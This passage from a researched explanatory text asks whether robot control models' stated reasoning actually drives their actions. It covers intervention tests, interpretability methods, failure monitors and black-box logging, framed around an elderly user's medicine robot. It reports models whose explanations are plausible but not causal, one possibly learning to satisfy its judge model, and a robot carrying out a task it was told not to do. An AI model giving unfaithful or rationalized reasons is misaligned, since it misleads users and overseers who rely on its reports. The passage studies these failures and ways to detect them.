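Zawalski and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA that writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before each movement. The model restates the task, makes a plan, picks the current step, names a direction such as "move left", and gives the positions of the gripper and the objects in the picture. It then predicts the seven movement tokens. It produces about 350 tokens for each movement instead of seven, but its success rate on difficult tasks was 28 percentage points higher than the original OpenVLA's.

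The recordings showed human operators steering a robot arm but didn't include their reasons, so other software had to supply them. One model described the scene, another marked the objects, and a program worked out the direction of each recorded movement. Google's language model Gemini then wrote a plan and a short explanation for each step. The robot therefore learned to imitate Gemini's plausible explanations of what a person had done. Its own traces might still guide the arm, but they would sound plausible even if they didn't.

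The process has a simple formula. Let *o* be the picture and the instruction, *z* the trace and *a* the action:

p(*a*, *z* | *o*) = p(*z* | *o*) × p(*a* | *z*, *o*)

The model first writes a trace that suits the picture and instruction, then chooses an action that suits all three. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which introduced a model of that name, argues that this makes choosing an action easier because the trace is a step-by-step plan. But the last term of the formula also includes *o*, so the model can still use the picture and instruction directly when it chooses the action, and the formula doesn't require it to use the trace.

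### Better performance without a truthful explanation

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance but may not reflect how the robot chose its action, from faithful reasoning, which does reflect that choice.

Training on reasoning traces can help a robot even if it doesn't write them while working. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on traces, then had it act without writing any. It succeeded in 89.4 per cent of attempts at a set of 90 simulated tasks, compared with 90.8 per cent for a controller that wrote out its reasoning every time. Learning to write traces had apparently taught the model to pick out useful features of a scene. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler made performance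 slightly worse, so the benefit didn't come from extra computation alone. On more varied tasks with a real arm, writing the trace still helped, as the robot was more likely to pick up the wrong object or bump into something without it.

Writing the trace takes time, so makers have a good reason to leave it out. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured about five seconds for each small movement with full reasoning on one graphics card. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a model that learned from traces for nearly a million robot recordings but acts without writing any. The model scored 86.9 per cent on a demanding simulated benchmark, compared with 70.8 per cent for a version trained without traces. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) describes another method that uses reasoning only during training.

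A maker could truthfully advertise such a robot as "trained to reason", but the robot would have no trace to read out to Ruth. If it gave her reasons anyway, a separate program would have to make them up, as in the AI rationalization that Páez worries about.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, its actions can improve while the reasoning doesn't. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving VLA. One had learned only from annotated driving examples, and the other had further training that rewarded good results. For 200 samples, an annotator looked at the camera image and both versions' reasoning, then judged whether the reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had predicted a path closer to a human driver's.

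The further-trained version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its reasoning was also better. But it often improved when neither version's reasoning fitted the scene, and sometimes when the annotator preferred the older version's reasoning. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving weak and inconclusive. Their comparison shows that better driving is poor evidence of better reasons, though it doesn't show that the stated reasoning had no effect on the car. Similarly, the maker of Ruth's robot could halve the number of wrong packets without making its spoken reasons more reliable.

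### Changing the words while the scene stays the same

The direct way to find out whether a stated reason matters is to change it. For Ruth's robot, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Put two boxes in the cupboard and let the robot write its trace, which includes the step "take the left-hand box".
2. Change that step to "take the right-hand box", and leave the picture and the instruction as they were.
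3. Let the robot carry on from there, and see which box it reaches for.

In symbols, let *z*<sub>k</sub> be the original step and *z*<sub>k</sub>′ the new one. "Do" means that the tester set the step, instead of the model choosing it. The tester compares

p(*a* | do(*z*<sub>k</sub> = *z*<sub>k</sub>′), *o*) with p(*a* | do(*z*<sub>k</sub> = *z*<sub>k</sub>), *o*)

If the two are the same, the step did not influence the action in that scene. If the hand now goes to the right-hand box, the step influenced the action in the direction its meaning suggests.

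Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly. In their definition, the new step must shape all the later steps, and the action must depend on the last of these alone:

p(*a* | do(*z*<sub>k</sub> = *z*<sub>k</sub>′), *o*, earlier steps) = the average of p(*a* | *z*<sub>K</sub>) over the later steps that follow from *z*<sub>k</sub>′

Here *z*<sub>K</sub> is the final step. The picture no longer appears on the right-hand side, so it can influence the action only through the words. This condition is probably too strict for a robot arm, because "Take the left-hand box" doesn't specify how far away the box is, and the arm needs the picture to find it. For Ruth's purposes, it would be enough if the words determined which box the robot took and the picture guided its hand.

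The test also needs controls, as *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) showed with a driving model called ORION. The model's actions generally matched its trace. At low speeds, for example, it sped up in 96.5 per cent of cases when its trace called for it. The researchers then took a trace that had made the car brake and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty simulated road. The trace shortened the car's predicted path in 81.9 per cent of steps, by an average of 0.437 metres.

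The same words in random order had almost exactly the same effect (81.4 per cent of steps and 0.429 metres), and a single word repeated over and over had nearly twice the effect. The text therefore influenced the car, but its meaning didn't, so the trace wasn't faithful. ORION's words and actions agreed because both responded to the same picture.

Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Its words and actions agreed less often than ORION's, but when the researchers replaced its trace, its planned path changed to fit the new meaning, becoming shorter if the trace mentioned an obstacle and longer if it called for acceleration. The simulator looked unlike the real roads in Alpamayo's training data, which may have weakened its vision and exaggerated the influence of the words. As a control, the researchers also put each model's own text back in, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.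 A maker that only checked whether a robot does what it says would have preferred ORION's explanations to Alpamayo's.

Duan and colleagues used another test, in which they cut the trace short. They made the model choose an action after only the first *i* steps and measured how far it was from the action that followed the complete trace:

AF<sub>i</sub> = ‖*A*<sub>i</sub> − *A*‖<sub>1</sub>

This measure adds up the differences between corresponding numbers in the two actions. A large value means the rest of the trace mattered. The value was notably low when the model wrote no reasoning, probably because it was built on OpenVLA, which had learned to act without any. The measure doesn't include a scrambled-text control, so it can't distinguish the influence of a trace's meaning from the kind of influence Nguyen and colleagues found in ORION.

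In the same study, the fastest controller updated the trace in the background while the arm moved, which cut the delay to about 0.7 seconds. It generally scored lower for faithfulness, probably because the trace lagged behind the movements. Ruth might therefore hear a reason for her robot's earlier movement rather than its current one.

### Whether the trace hangs together

Foutter and colleagues consider interventions impractical as a direct goal for training, so they use a substitute that needs only the finished trace. Their driving model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and then plans a path. A judge checks whether five pairs of these agree. Applied to Ruth's robot, the pairs might be:

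| Pair | Example of agreement |
|---|---|
| Scene and description | The label is torn, and the trace mentions a torn label |
| Description and justification | Because of the tear, the robot "can't confirm the strength" |
| Justification and decision | As it can't confirm the strength, it will "leave the box" |
| Decision and movement | The trace reads "leave the box", and the arm draws back |
| Justification and movement | Drawing back makes sense if the strength is uncertain |

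Each of the five pairs scores 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the judge multiplies the scores, so one inconsistent pair brings the total to 0. Even if each pair independently had a 90 per cent chance of passing, only 59 per cent of traces would pass.

If the judge makes no mistakes, a faithful trace will always pass, because steps that really produced one another fit together. But an unfaithful trace can also pass. Suppose the robot recognises packets by their colour, while its trace reads, "The label shows the evening tablets, so I'll take this box." The label does show the evening tablets and the robot does take the box, so all five pairs agree even though the label played no part in the choice.

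Foutter and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to judge the pairs, using labels from Gemini. In a check of 100 traces, Gemini had agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the pair. The researchers then rewarded a driving model both for accurate paths and for traces that Pinocchio found consistent. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of its traces passed all five checks, compared with 57.5 per cent for a model rewarded for reasoning like an expert's and 43.4 per cent for one rewarded only for accurate paths. The study's summary reports these gains as 4 and 18 per cent, but they are percentage points. The new model's average path error was about 4 per cent larger than that of the model rewarded only for accuracy.

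Gemini supplied the labels for Pinocchio and also scored the final results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. The reward could also have taught the model to give more consistent explanations without making the car's actions depend more on them.

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the models responded to rare events by using image-editing software to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Because this changes the picture instead of the trace, it tests whether words and actions both respond to the world. Using Gemini as the judge, they found that the new model's reasoning and path responded appropriately, and for matching reasons, in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. That is 1.6 times as often, but the difference is between about five scenes and three.

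On the separate scores, the new model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8 per cent of scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 18.2 per cent. In about three-quarters of the scenes where the car planned a suitable path, the trace didn't give a suitable reason for it. Even a model trained for consistency often seems to have reacted to something its explanation left out.

### A correct trace with a wrong instruction

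A trace can still strongly affect what a robot does. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* with DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new trace before every ten small movements. They used ten simulated tasks on the same tabletop, such as turning on a stove. The picture fit all ten tasks, so the robot could tell which one the user wanted only from words.

The researchers gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong object. In one condition, the robot wrote its own trace from that instruction. In the other, they supplied a trace that the same model had written from the current picture and the correct instruction. The robot made 600 attempts in each condition.

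| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Wrong | The robot's own | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct, supplied by the researchers | 59.3% |

The correct trace raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with gains of 10.0 to 86.7 points across all ten tasks. Nothing else the robot received named the right goal, so the words in the trace must have influenced its actions. But success was still 38.0 points lower than with a correct instruction, while the researchers had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the robot directly, the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted its actions, or the method of inserting the trace may have had a side effect. Trinh and colleagues also didn't test the wrong instruction without a trace, so they can't separate the benefit of adding a correct trace from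 that of removing a wrong one.

Text that can correct a robot can also mislead it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related trade-off. If a robot's actions closely follow its reasoning trace, mistakes in the trace cause the robot to act wrongly. If its actions don't follow the trace closely, the trace can't explain them.

A later study of the same model seems to contradict Trinh and colleagues. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA correct instructions and altered only the traces, running the same 100 attempts each time. The robot succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts with its own traces, 89 per cent with corrected ones, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with none. None of these differences is statistically significant, but a test this small could have missed a real effect of up to about ten points.

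They also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the robot's trace. When the trace included an intention to grasp or let go, the gripper moved that way in the next few moments only 9.0 per cent of the time. It moved the opposite way 14.9 per cent of the time, and otherwise it hardly moved. Some of these intentions may have been for later, since the gripper has to reach a box before grasping it, but that wouldn't explain why it moved the wrong way more often than the right way.

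The two studies' results probably differ because the robots had different information besides the trace. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, the right goal was given only in the trace. In the experiment by Karnik and colleagues, the goal was already in the instruction and the picture showed where everything was, so the robot could do without the trace. The same trace may therefore influence which object a robot goes for but have little effect on when it closes its hand. It can help cause the robot's behaviour and still be incomplete, because it omits other causes, or ungrounded, because it describes things that aren't there.

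How much a robot's stated reasons drive its actions also varies between models. Karnik and colleagues corrected Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as it drove, and its collision rate on 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. Training may account for some of the variation. *ARC* (2026) reports that a model can learn to write good reasoning while still predicting its actions from the picture. When the reasoning in the training data linked the current situation to the next action and its intended effect, the part of the model that produces movements drew more on the words. This evidence comes from inside the model. Changing the words would show whether the robot also acts on their meaning.

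### What the maker can tell Ruth

These studies tested cars and robot arms, mostly in simulation, and the results differed between models and even between two uses of one model. The maker of a medicine robot therefore can't borrow them as evidence that its own robot's reasons are true. It has to test its own controller, and the evidence it needs depends on what the robot says:

| The robot says | The maker needs to show |
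|---|---|
| "I read this label as 5 mg." | How often it reads labels correctly |
| "I'm going to take the left-hand box." | How often it then takes that box |
| "I took this box because it's your evening tablet." | That changing the reason changes the choice |
| "That was my only reason." | That nothing outside the trace affects the choice |

Ruth can check the first two statements herself by reading the label and watching the arm. But however long she watches, she can't check whether the robot's stated reason caused its action, since words and actions can agree without one causing the other, as ORION's example shows. No practical number of tests could establish the last statement, so the robot shouldn't make it.

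Suppose the maker runs 200 trials in test kitchens. When testers change the box named in the trace, the robot takes the newly named box 170 times. When they scramble the words, it changes its choice only eight times. The maker can fairly tell Ruth that the box her robot names usually determines the box it takes. In another 200 trials, the label doesn't match the prescription, but testers change "the label doesn't match" in the trace to "the label matches". The robot still stops 150 times. Something other than that sentence is usually enough to stop it, so the maker shouldn't let it say, "I've stopped because the label doesn't match."

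To look for the missing cause, the testers can keep the trace fixed and change the scene. If the robot stops when they put the same tablets in a box of another colour, the box's colour affects its actions even though its trace never mentions colour. Studying the model's internal features may reveal other possible causes.

For now, the robot could say, "I've stopped. I read this label as 5 mg, and your prescription is for 10 mg." This gives Ruth two facts to check without claiming that either caused the stop. She may still assume that they did, as most people would, so the robot could add, "I'm not certain that's why I stopped."

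A better solution is to make the robot's stated reason the actual cause of its action. The maker could add a written rule that compares the label with the prescription and halts the arm if they differ. The software can record when that rule stops the robot, so the robot can accurately report why it stopped. A learned model would still have to read the label and might misread it, but Ruth would know which step to check. The maker can't write a rule for every movement of the arm, but it can write rules for the few decisions that could harm her.

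The printed notice could then read: "Before it moves, your robot writes a short description of what it sees and plans to do. In our tests, it took the box named in the description in 17 of 20 trials, even when we had changed the name. Its descriptions can leave things out. When it says a safety rule stopped it, that is a record of what happened. Any other reason it gives is its best description, and you should check the label yourself." The maker would have to rerun these tests along with its others after each update, because the arm could follow the descriptions less closely even if they sounded the same.

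## Looking inside a learned controller

A reasoning trace may leave out what caused the arm to move, so the maker of Ruth's robot might examine the controller itself instead. A learned controller contains no written rules such as "stop if the label is torn". OpenVLA, for example, has about seven billion weights, which training adjusted together until the model's movements resembled those in its recordings. The weights that affect how it treats a torn label therefore probably also help it open the cupboard. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such models with traditional robotics, where engineers build controllers from explicit models of how an arm moves.

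Researchers can instead study the model's activity, the numbers it computes while turning a picture into a movement. A VLA works in layers, and each main layer of OpenVLA produces 4,096 numbers for every token. Because the activity changes with the scene while the weights stay the same, a researcher can compare the activity for a torn label with that for an intact one.

### Reading and changing the activity

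A probe is a simple formula that looks for one piece of information. To find out whether the activity in Ruth's robot reflects that the gripper is holding a packet, a researcher would:

1. run the robot many times, recording the activity *h* at one layer and whether the gripper held a packet;
2. fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high when it did and low when it didn't;
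3. check the formula on new runs.

If the probe's formula is right much more often than chance, that layer contains the information. But a probe can detect only information that the researcher thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for patterns without being given any labels. It has to deal with superposition: a model represents more things than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several things. Suppose a layer had two numbers, and (1, 0) meant "gripper closing", (0, 1) "label torn" and (0.7, 0.7) "arm going down". Activity of (0.7, 0.7) could mean that the arm is going down, or that the gripper is closing and the label is torn, each at a strength of 0.7. The autoencoder learns a long list of such patterns, called features, and rebuilds the activity *x* as a weighted sum of them, *x̂*. Training minimises

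‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features. Both readings give a perfect copy here, but "arm going down" has a total strength of 1 and the alternative has 1.4, so the autoencoder represents the input as "arm going down". That is usually a sensible guess, because most things are absent most of the time, but it would be wrong if the label was torn.

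An accurate copy of a model's internal activity can still omit information the robot needs. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained autoencoders to copy the activity inside π<sub>0.5</sub>, a VLA from Physical Intelligence that plans 50 small movements at a time. One autoencoder averaged the activity over all 50 movements and still captured more than 95 per cent of its variation. But when the researchers put this copy back into the model, the model's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, because averaging had blurred the difference between approaching an object and handling it. An autoencoder that treated each movement separately kept the rate at 81.3 per cent.

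Activation patching looks for causes by swapping activity between runs. Suppose Ruth's robot takes her tablets from a blue box but stops when the pharmacy supplies them in a white one. A tester could:

1. record the activity at every layer while the robot looks at the blue box;
2. show it the white box, and confirm that it stops;
3. show it the white box again, but replace the activity at one layer with the recording from the blue box;
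4. see whether the arm now reaches out, and repeat for the other layers.

If replacing one layer's activity makes the arm move, that layer carries information about the boxes that affects whether the arm stops. The effect of a patch is *M*(patched run) − *M*(unpatched run), where *M* is any useful measure, such as the distance between the planned movement and the correct one.

Steering changes a feature directly while the robot runs, which also tests whether the feature's name is right. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) gave features names from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped", and counted a name only if it was correct at least 90 per cent of the time on new runs. They then held 14 of OpenVLA's movement features at a high value. For 12 of them, the share of steps in which the arm made the named movement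 rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. In π<sub>0.5</sub>, however, turning up the feature for movement in one direction cut such movements from 36 to 6 per cent of steps, so the feature controlled the arm in the opposite direction to its name.

### Making an arm move slowly

Häon and colleagues steered VLAs without training an autoencoder. These models keep much of the vocabulary they learned from text, and each neuron in certain layers makes some words more likely. The researchers listed the top words for each neuron, picked groups of neurons associated with "fast" or "slow", and held their activity at a set value while the model ran.

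They first tried this with OpenVLA on ten long tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, with ten runs of each task per setting. Movements were on average 27.73 per cent larger with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" groups. The effect ranged from almost nothing to large, depending on how many neurons the researchers changed and how strongly.

They then used a real UR5 arm with another model, π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, trained on 75 recordings of the arm lifting a toy penguin to various heights and 120 of it moving a toy seal at various speeds. Over ten runs each, steering with the "low" neurons gave the lowest lifts, and steering with the "slow" neurons gave the smallest predicted movements. The arm carried out only the unsteered movements in the speed test, so the slowdown was not observed on the arm itself. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because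 the model's normal movements were already high and fast. Random neurons also had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

So a maker could conceivably give Ruth a "gentler" dial connected to a few neurons in the robot's controller. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks. A written speed limit on the motors would be safer for her.

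### Instructions that are present but not followed

Grant and colleagues studied five VLAs and one controller without language, in more than 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated. In one experiment they changed the instruction and left the scene alone. A probe on the later layers of each VLA could identify the kind of instruction it had received with over 99 per cent accuracy. The robots' behaviour often depended on the instruction much less, as their success rates with no instruction at all show:

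| Model | Scene makes the task clear: normal | No instruction | Scene allows several tasks: normal | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | not reported | not reported |

Four of the five models often did the task without being told to when the scene made it fairly clear, but they needed the instruction when the scene allowed several tasks. In a separate test, π<sub>0.5</sub> was told *not* to do a task and did it anyway in 96.7 per cent of 30 runs, compared with 86.7 per cent when the instruction was normal. Thirty runs of one model is a small sample, but the result is alarming for someone who wants to refuse a tablet. Ruth could say, "Don't bring my tablet tonight," and the robot might still set off for the cupboard,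 even though a probe could find the "don't" in its activity.

A model with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let *s* be 1 when the packet is in view and *r* be 1 when Ruth has refused it, and suppose the next layer computes

reach = 1 × *s* + 0 × *r*

A probe can read her refusal, *r*, correctly every time, yet the arm still reaches whenever the controller detects the packet, because the weight on *r* is zero. Her refusal would stop the arm only if the model used something like *s* − *r*. A probe could read *r* equally well in both models, but a tester can tell them apart by changing *r* and watching the arm.

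The same information may affect a robot's behavior in one scene and not in another. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words in scenes that allowed several tasks, and π<sub>0.5</sub> completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 runs. Adding one pattern of activity derived from the real instruction raised this to 113, while adding a random pattern of the same size resulted in six. So the instruction could direct the robot when the picture left the choice open. A maker that tests its robot only in such scenes could wrongly conclude that the robot always follows instructions.

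The researchers also recorded activity during one task in the part of the model that produces movements, then inserted it while the model faced another task. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 runs, π<sub>0.5</sub> followed the path of the recorded task. The figure was 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5, so a finding about one model may not hold for another. With the swap, a real arm running π<sub>0.5</sub> performed the recorded task in all 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the swap.

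When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm with the inserted activity went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or the wrong block. Grant and colleagues infer that the activity encodes a path to a place, not an idea such as "pick up the toy". But inserting the activity also cut off much of the arm's ability to respond to its camera, and without the insertion the arm went to the object's new position. So the experiment shows what the inserted activity contains, not that the robot normally ignores where things are.

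### How two models process changed wording

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used patching to find out which words matter. They gave π<sub>0.5</sub> and a newer GR00T, N1.7, 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks. They changed the instructions in five ways: substituting a synonym, substituting a more general word (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction, naming an object that wasn't there, and deleting the instruction. Then they swapped activity between the original and changed versions, layer by layer, and measured how far each model's output was from the recorded movement.

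Reversed directions and missing instructions strongly affected both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T it had about as much effect as using a synonym. If Ruth asked for a medicine that wasn't in the cupboard, a similar model might reach for whatever was there. The maker should have a separate program check that the requested item exists before the arm moves.

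Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that a change in a model's representations need not be "behaviourally load-bearing". Their GR00T result suggests that even a small change can be, since reversing a direction had a large effect on the movement but hardly changed the overall pattern of activity. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

Patching every layer separately takes a lot of computing, so researchers often estimate the effects from the slope of the error instead. For GR00T, the estimates closely matched real patching, with a correlation of 0.946. For π<sub>0.5</sub>, the correlation was only 0.089 and the estimated effect had the wrong sign for reversed directions, so the estimates would have misled anyone inspecting that model.

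The study compared every output with the original demonstration, so if a tester changed "left" to "right" and the model correctly went right, its error would be larger. The results therefore show that words influence the movement, but not that the models understood them. No robot moved during the study, so it is also unclear whether a change in the predicted movement would have affected a task's success.

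### What users, engineers and assessors could get from this

A warning drawn from a robot's features might help Ruth, though a list of those features would not. Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that compares a robot's features with those from successful runs. On a real arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, their best version caught eight of 11 failures with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. A language model then wrote a note from the features about what had gone wrong, but it named the right failure in only three of the eight cases the researchers could check. Ruth's robot could therefore pass on the alarm but should leave out the diagnosis.

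A warning also has to come early enough to act on. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, restarted simulated runs of OpenVLA from many saved moments to estimate when a failure became practically unavoidable. At its most sensitive setting, their alarm caught 88 per cent of failures before that point but went off in 64 per cent of successful runs. At the strictest setting, the figures were 33 and 14 per cent.

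OpenVLA failed about half the time in those tests, and false alarms are a much bigger problem for a robot that rarely fails. If Ruth's robot failed on ten of 1,000 trips, the strictest setting would give her about three useful warnings and 139 false ones, and she would soon start ignoring them. The alarm might also miss the mistake she most needs to hear about, because a robot that smoothly delivers the wrong packet may look much the same internally as one that is succeeding.

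*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes methods that use a second model to put a network's activity into words or answer questions about it. Ruth might find the second model's output easy to follow, but it needs the same tests as a reasoning trace.

Engineers can make better use of a controller's internals because they can test a clue with an experiment. Grant and colleagues suggest that if a robot moves without hesitation to the wrong place, the fault probably lies in the part of the model that produces movements. If it never settles on a movement, the part that interprets pictures and words is the likelier cause. The researchers derived these rules from faults they had induced, so the rules are only a guide to where to look first. An engineer might also find that a feature responds only to a few particular recordings. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026),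 in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that small training datasets increase this kind of memorisation, while larger ones encourage general features. A maker that found such a feature after recording only three kitchens would have good reason to record more.

This work is expensive. Grant and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips and trained more than 520 autoencoders. A small robot company may not be able to afford that much computing for every update.

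An assessor needs evidence for specific claims. If the maker says that a "refusal" feature stops the arm, the assessor could ask how accurate the feature is in homes whose data wasn't used to name it, and what happens when testers switch it on and off in a moving robot. As a control, testers could change a random feature by the same amount. The tests must use the version in Ruth's home, and the assessor may need confidential access to the weights to repeat them. Even then, a successful test supports only the claim about refusals. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions against assuming that a robot model's features will separate neatly into concepts, so a complete list of them would not be a rule book for the robot.

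### When nobody can read the inside

The maker can avoid some of these problems by leaving less to the learned model. A pharmacist could fill a dispenser that releases one dose at eight o'clock under a short written program. The learned model would then only control how the robot carries the cup, though the robot could still spill it. An engineer could read the dispenser's whole program, and nobody would have to work out how the model recognises packets. But the household would need another machine, the pharmacist would have to refill it, and a midweek change of prescription would mean an extra visit.

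Another approach keeps the learned model but adds readable rules around it. For Ruth, the most valuable rule would be that a written program never starts the trip if she says no or presses a button. Then the model wouldn't need to interpret "don't" correctly. The button is more reliable than speech because speech recognition can get her words wrong.

The rule that checks each packet against the prescription could rely on a barcode scanner. Suppose the model picks the wrong packet on 200 of 1,000 evening trips, as in the maker's tests. Suppose also that the scanner stops 99 per cent of wrong packets and mistakenly rejects 2 per cent of right ones. Then:

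- wrong packets delivered: 200 × 0.01 = 2
- trips stopped: 200 × 0.99 + 800 × 0.02 = 214

The rule makes the robot safer by cutting wrong deliveries from 200 to two. But it doesn't make the robot any better at finding Ruth's tablets, so on more than one evening in five she has to wait for another attempt or get help.

The scanner works well because it has its own light and doesn't depend on the learned model. If the rule relied on the same model to read the label, the weak kitchen lamp could cause the wrong choice and also keep the rule from catching it. Some risks have no suitable sensor. A rule can limit the arm's speed, but nobody can write a precise test for whether its movements frighten Ruth. Each extra rule also needs maintenance and may conflict with the others.

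The maker can publish test results for whatever the rules don't cover, but a good average may depend on narrow conditions. Grant and colleagues report that π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeds in 92 to 98 per cent of attempts on LIBERO's standard tasks but only 8 to 38 per cent when the objects are in different positions. On one task, it failed from all 25 starting layouts in one group but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the neighbouring groups. The average for the three groups is 57 per cent, which is not close to the success rate in any of them.

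The maker therefore has to report results separately for different cupboards, lighting and packaging. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 faultless trips, so ten sets of conditions would take about 30,000, or 2,500 hours of robot time at five minutes a trip. If the maker can run only some of those tests, it should list the conditions it left out, so that Ruth or her daughter can see whether a kitchen like Ruth's is among them.

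## Keeping records and deciding who may read them

Test results show how well a robot usually performs, but not why Ruth's tablet didn't arrive last Tuesday. To find that out, somebody needs a record of what the robot detected, decided and did that evening. Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017).

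### The ethical black box

An ethical black box is a device or software module that securely stores time-stamped data about a robot's operation. Its inventors call it "ethical" because they think putting robots among people without one is irresponsible. Winfield wants the law to require one in every robot, as UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* explains.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for what a robot's log should contain. One record describes the robot and gives contact details for a person responsible for it. Another describes the log itself, including the dates of its oldest and newest entries. The rest cover the robot's operation. They can include the battery level, the requested and actual positions of each motor, camera images, sound, commands, replies, and a code for each decision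 with a reason attached. In the draft's example, the recorded reason for a wheeled robot's left turn is "obstacle detected".

Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft suggests saving motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and commands whenever they occur. Once the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. With images of about 300 kilobytes, as in the draft's example, one camera would produce about 2.7 gigabytes a day, and a 64-gigabyte card would hold about 24 days of images.

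The draft makes every field for sensors, movements and decisions optional, so a recorder could comply without storing any decisions. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents, which reveals accidental damage. But this checksum is not cryptographic, so anyone who altered a record could calculate a new one to match. A maker could fix this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, much as it might for a rule file.

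Winfield and colleagues also hope the recorder will help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that the robot would then have to read its own log, which would break the one-way rule. A separate program on Ruth's phone could read the log and answer her instead.

### A log of one missed tablet

Suppose that Ruth's robot, running on a learned controller, sets out one evening and comes back with nothing. Its log might look like this:

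| Time | Part of the robot | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00:00 | Written rule | Eight o'clock: start evening trip |
| 20:00:01 | System | Controller version 4.2, new on Monday; no remote operator |
| 20:01:10 | Camera | Image of the cupboard shelf |
| 20:01:12 | Learned model | Trace: "The evening tablets are in the left-hand box. Reach for it." |
| 20:01:14 | Arm | Requested 10 cm forward; moved 10 cm |
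| 20:01:16 | Arm | Requested no movement; moved 0 cm |
| 20:03:16 | Written rule | No movement for two minutes: end trip |
| 20:04:05 | Speaker | "I couldn't bring your tablet." No reply detected |

An engineer could learn from this record that the robot set out on time with new software and nobody steering it. The arm moved as far as the controller requested and stopped when the requests stopped, so it didn't jam. The entry showing that a written rule ended the trip is reliable. The rule that compares the label with the prescription has no entry, so it wasn't what stopped the arm.

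The log doesn't show why the learned model stopped requesting movement. The model's trace doesn't explain this either, since the robot planned to reach for the box and then didn't. A more detailed log would narrow down the possible causes. *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether robots notice and fix their own failures, includes logs from nearly 90 hours of simulated work. They record two camera images, the arm's position and the movement command twenty times a second. They also include any reasoning messages that the software around the model made public. With such a log, an engineer could look at the picture in front of the robot when it stopped, but would still have to guess what in the picture mattered.

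Reasons are easier to log in a robot that works in separate steps. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) describes software that records a robot's sensor data and commands, how it interpreted what it saw, and how it verified its work. Such a robot might log "label found, strength unreadable". A vision-language-action model goes from picture to movement without a step like this to log, unless the maker adds one.

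To find the cause, an engineer would have to load version 4.2, give it the recorded images and see whether it stopped again, then repeat the test with the box a different colour or a shadow removed. Recording one image every ten seconds might not capture what made it stop. The maker must also have kept a working copy of version 4.2 and any random numbers the model used that evening.

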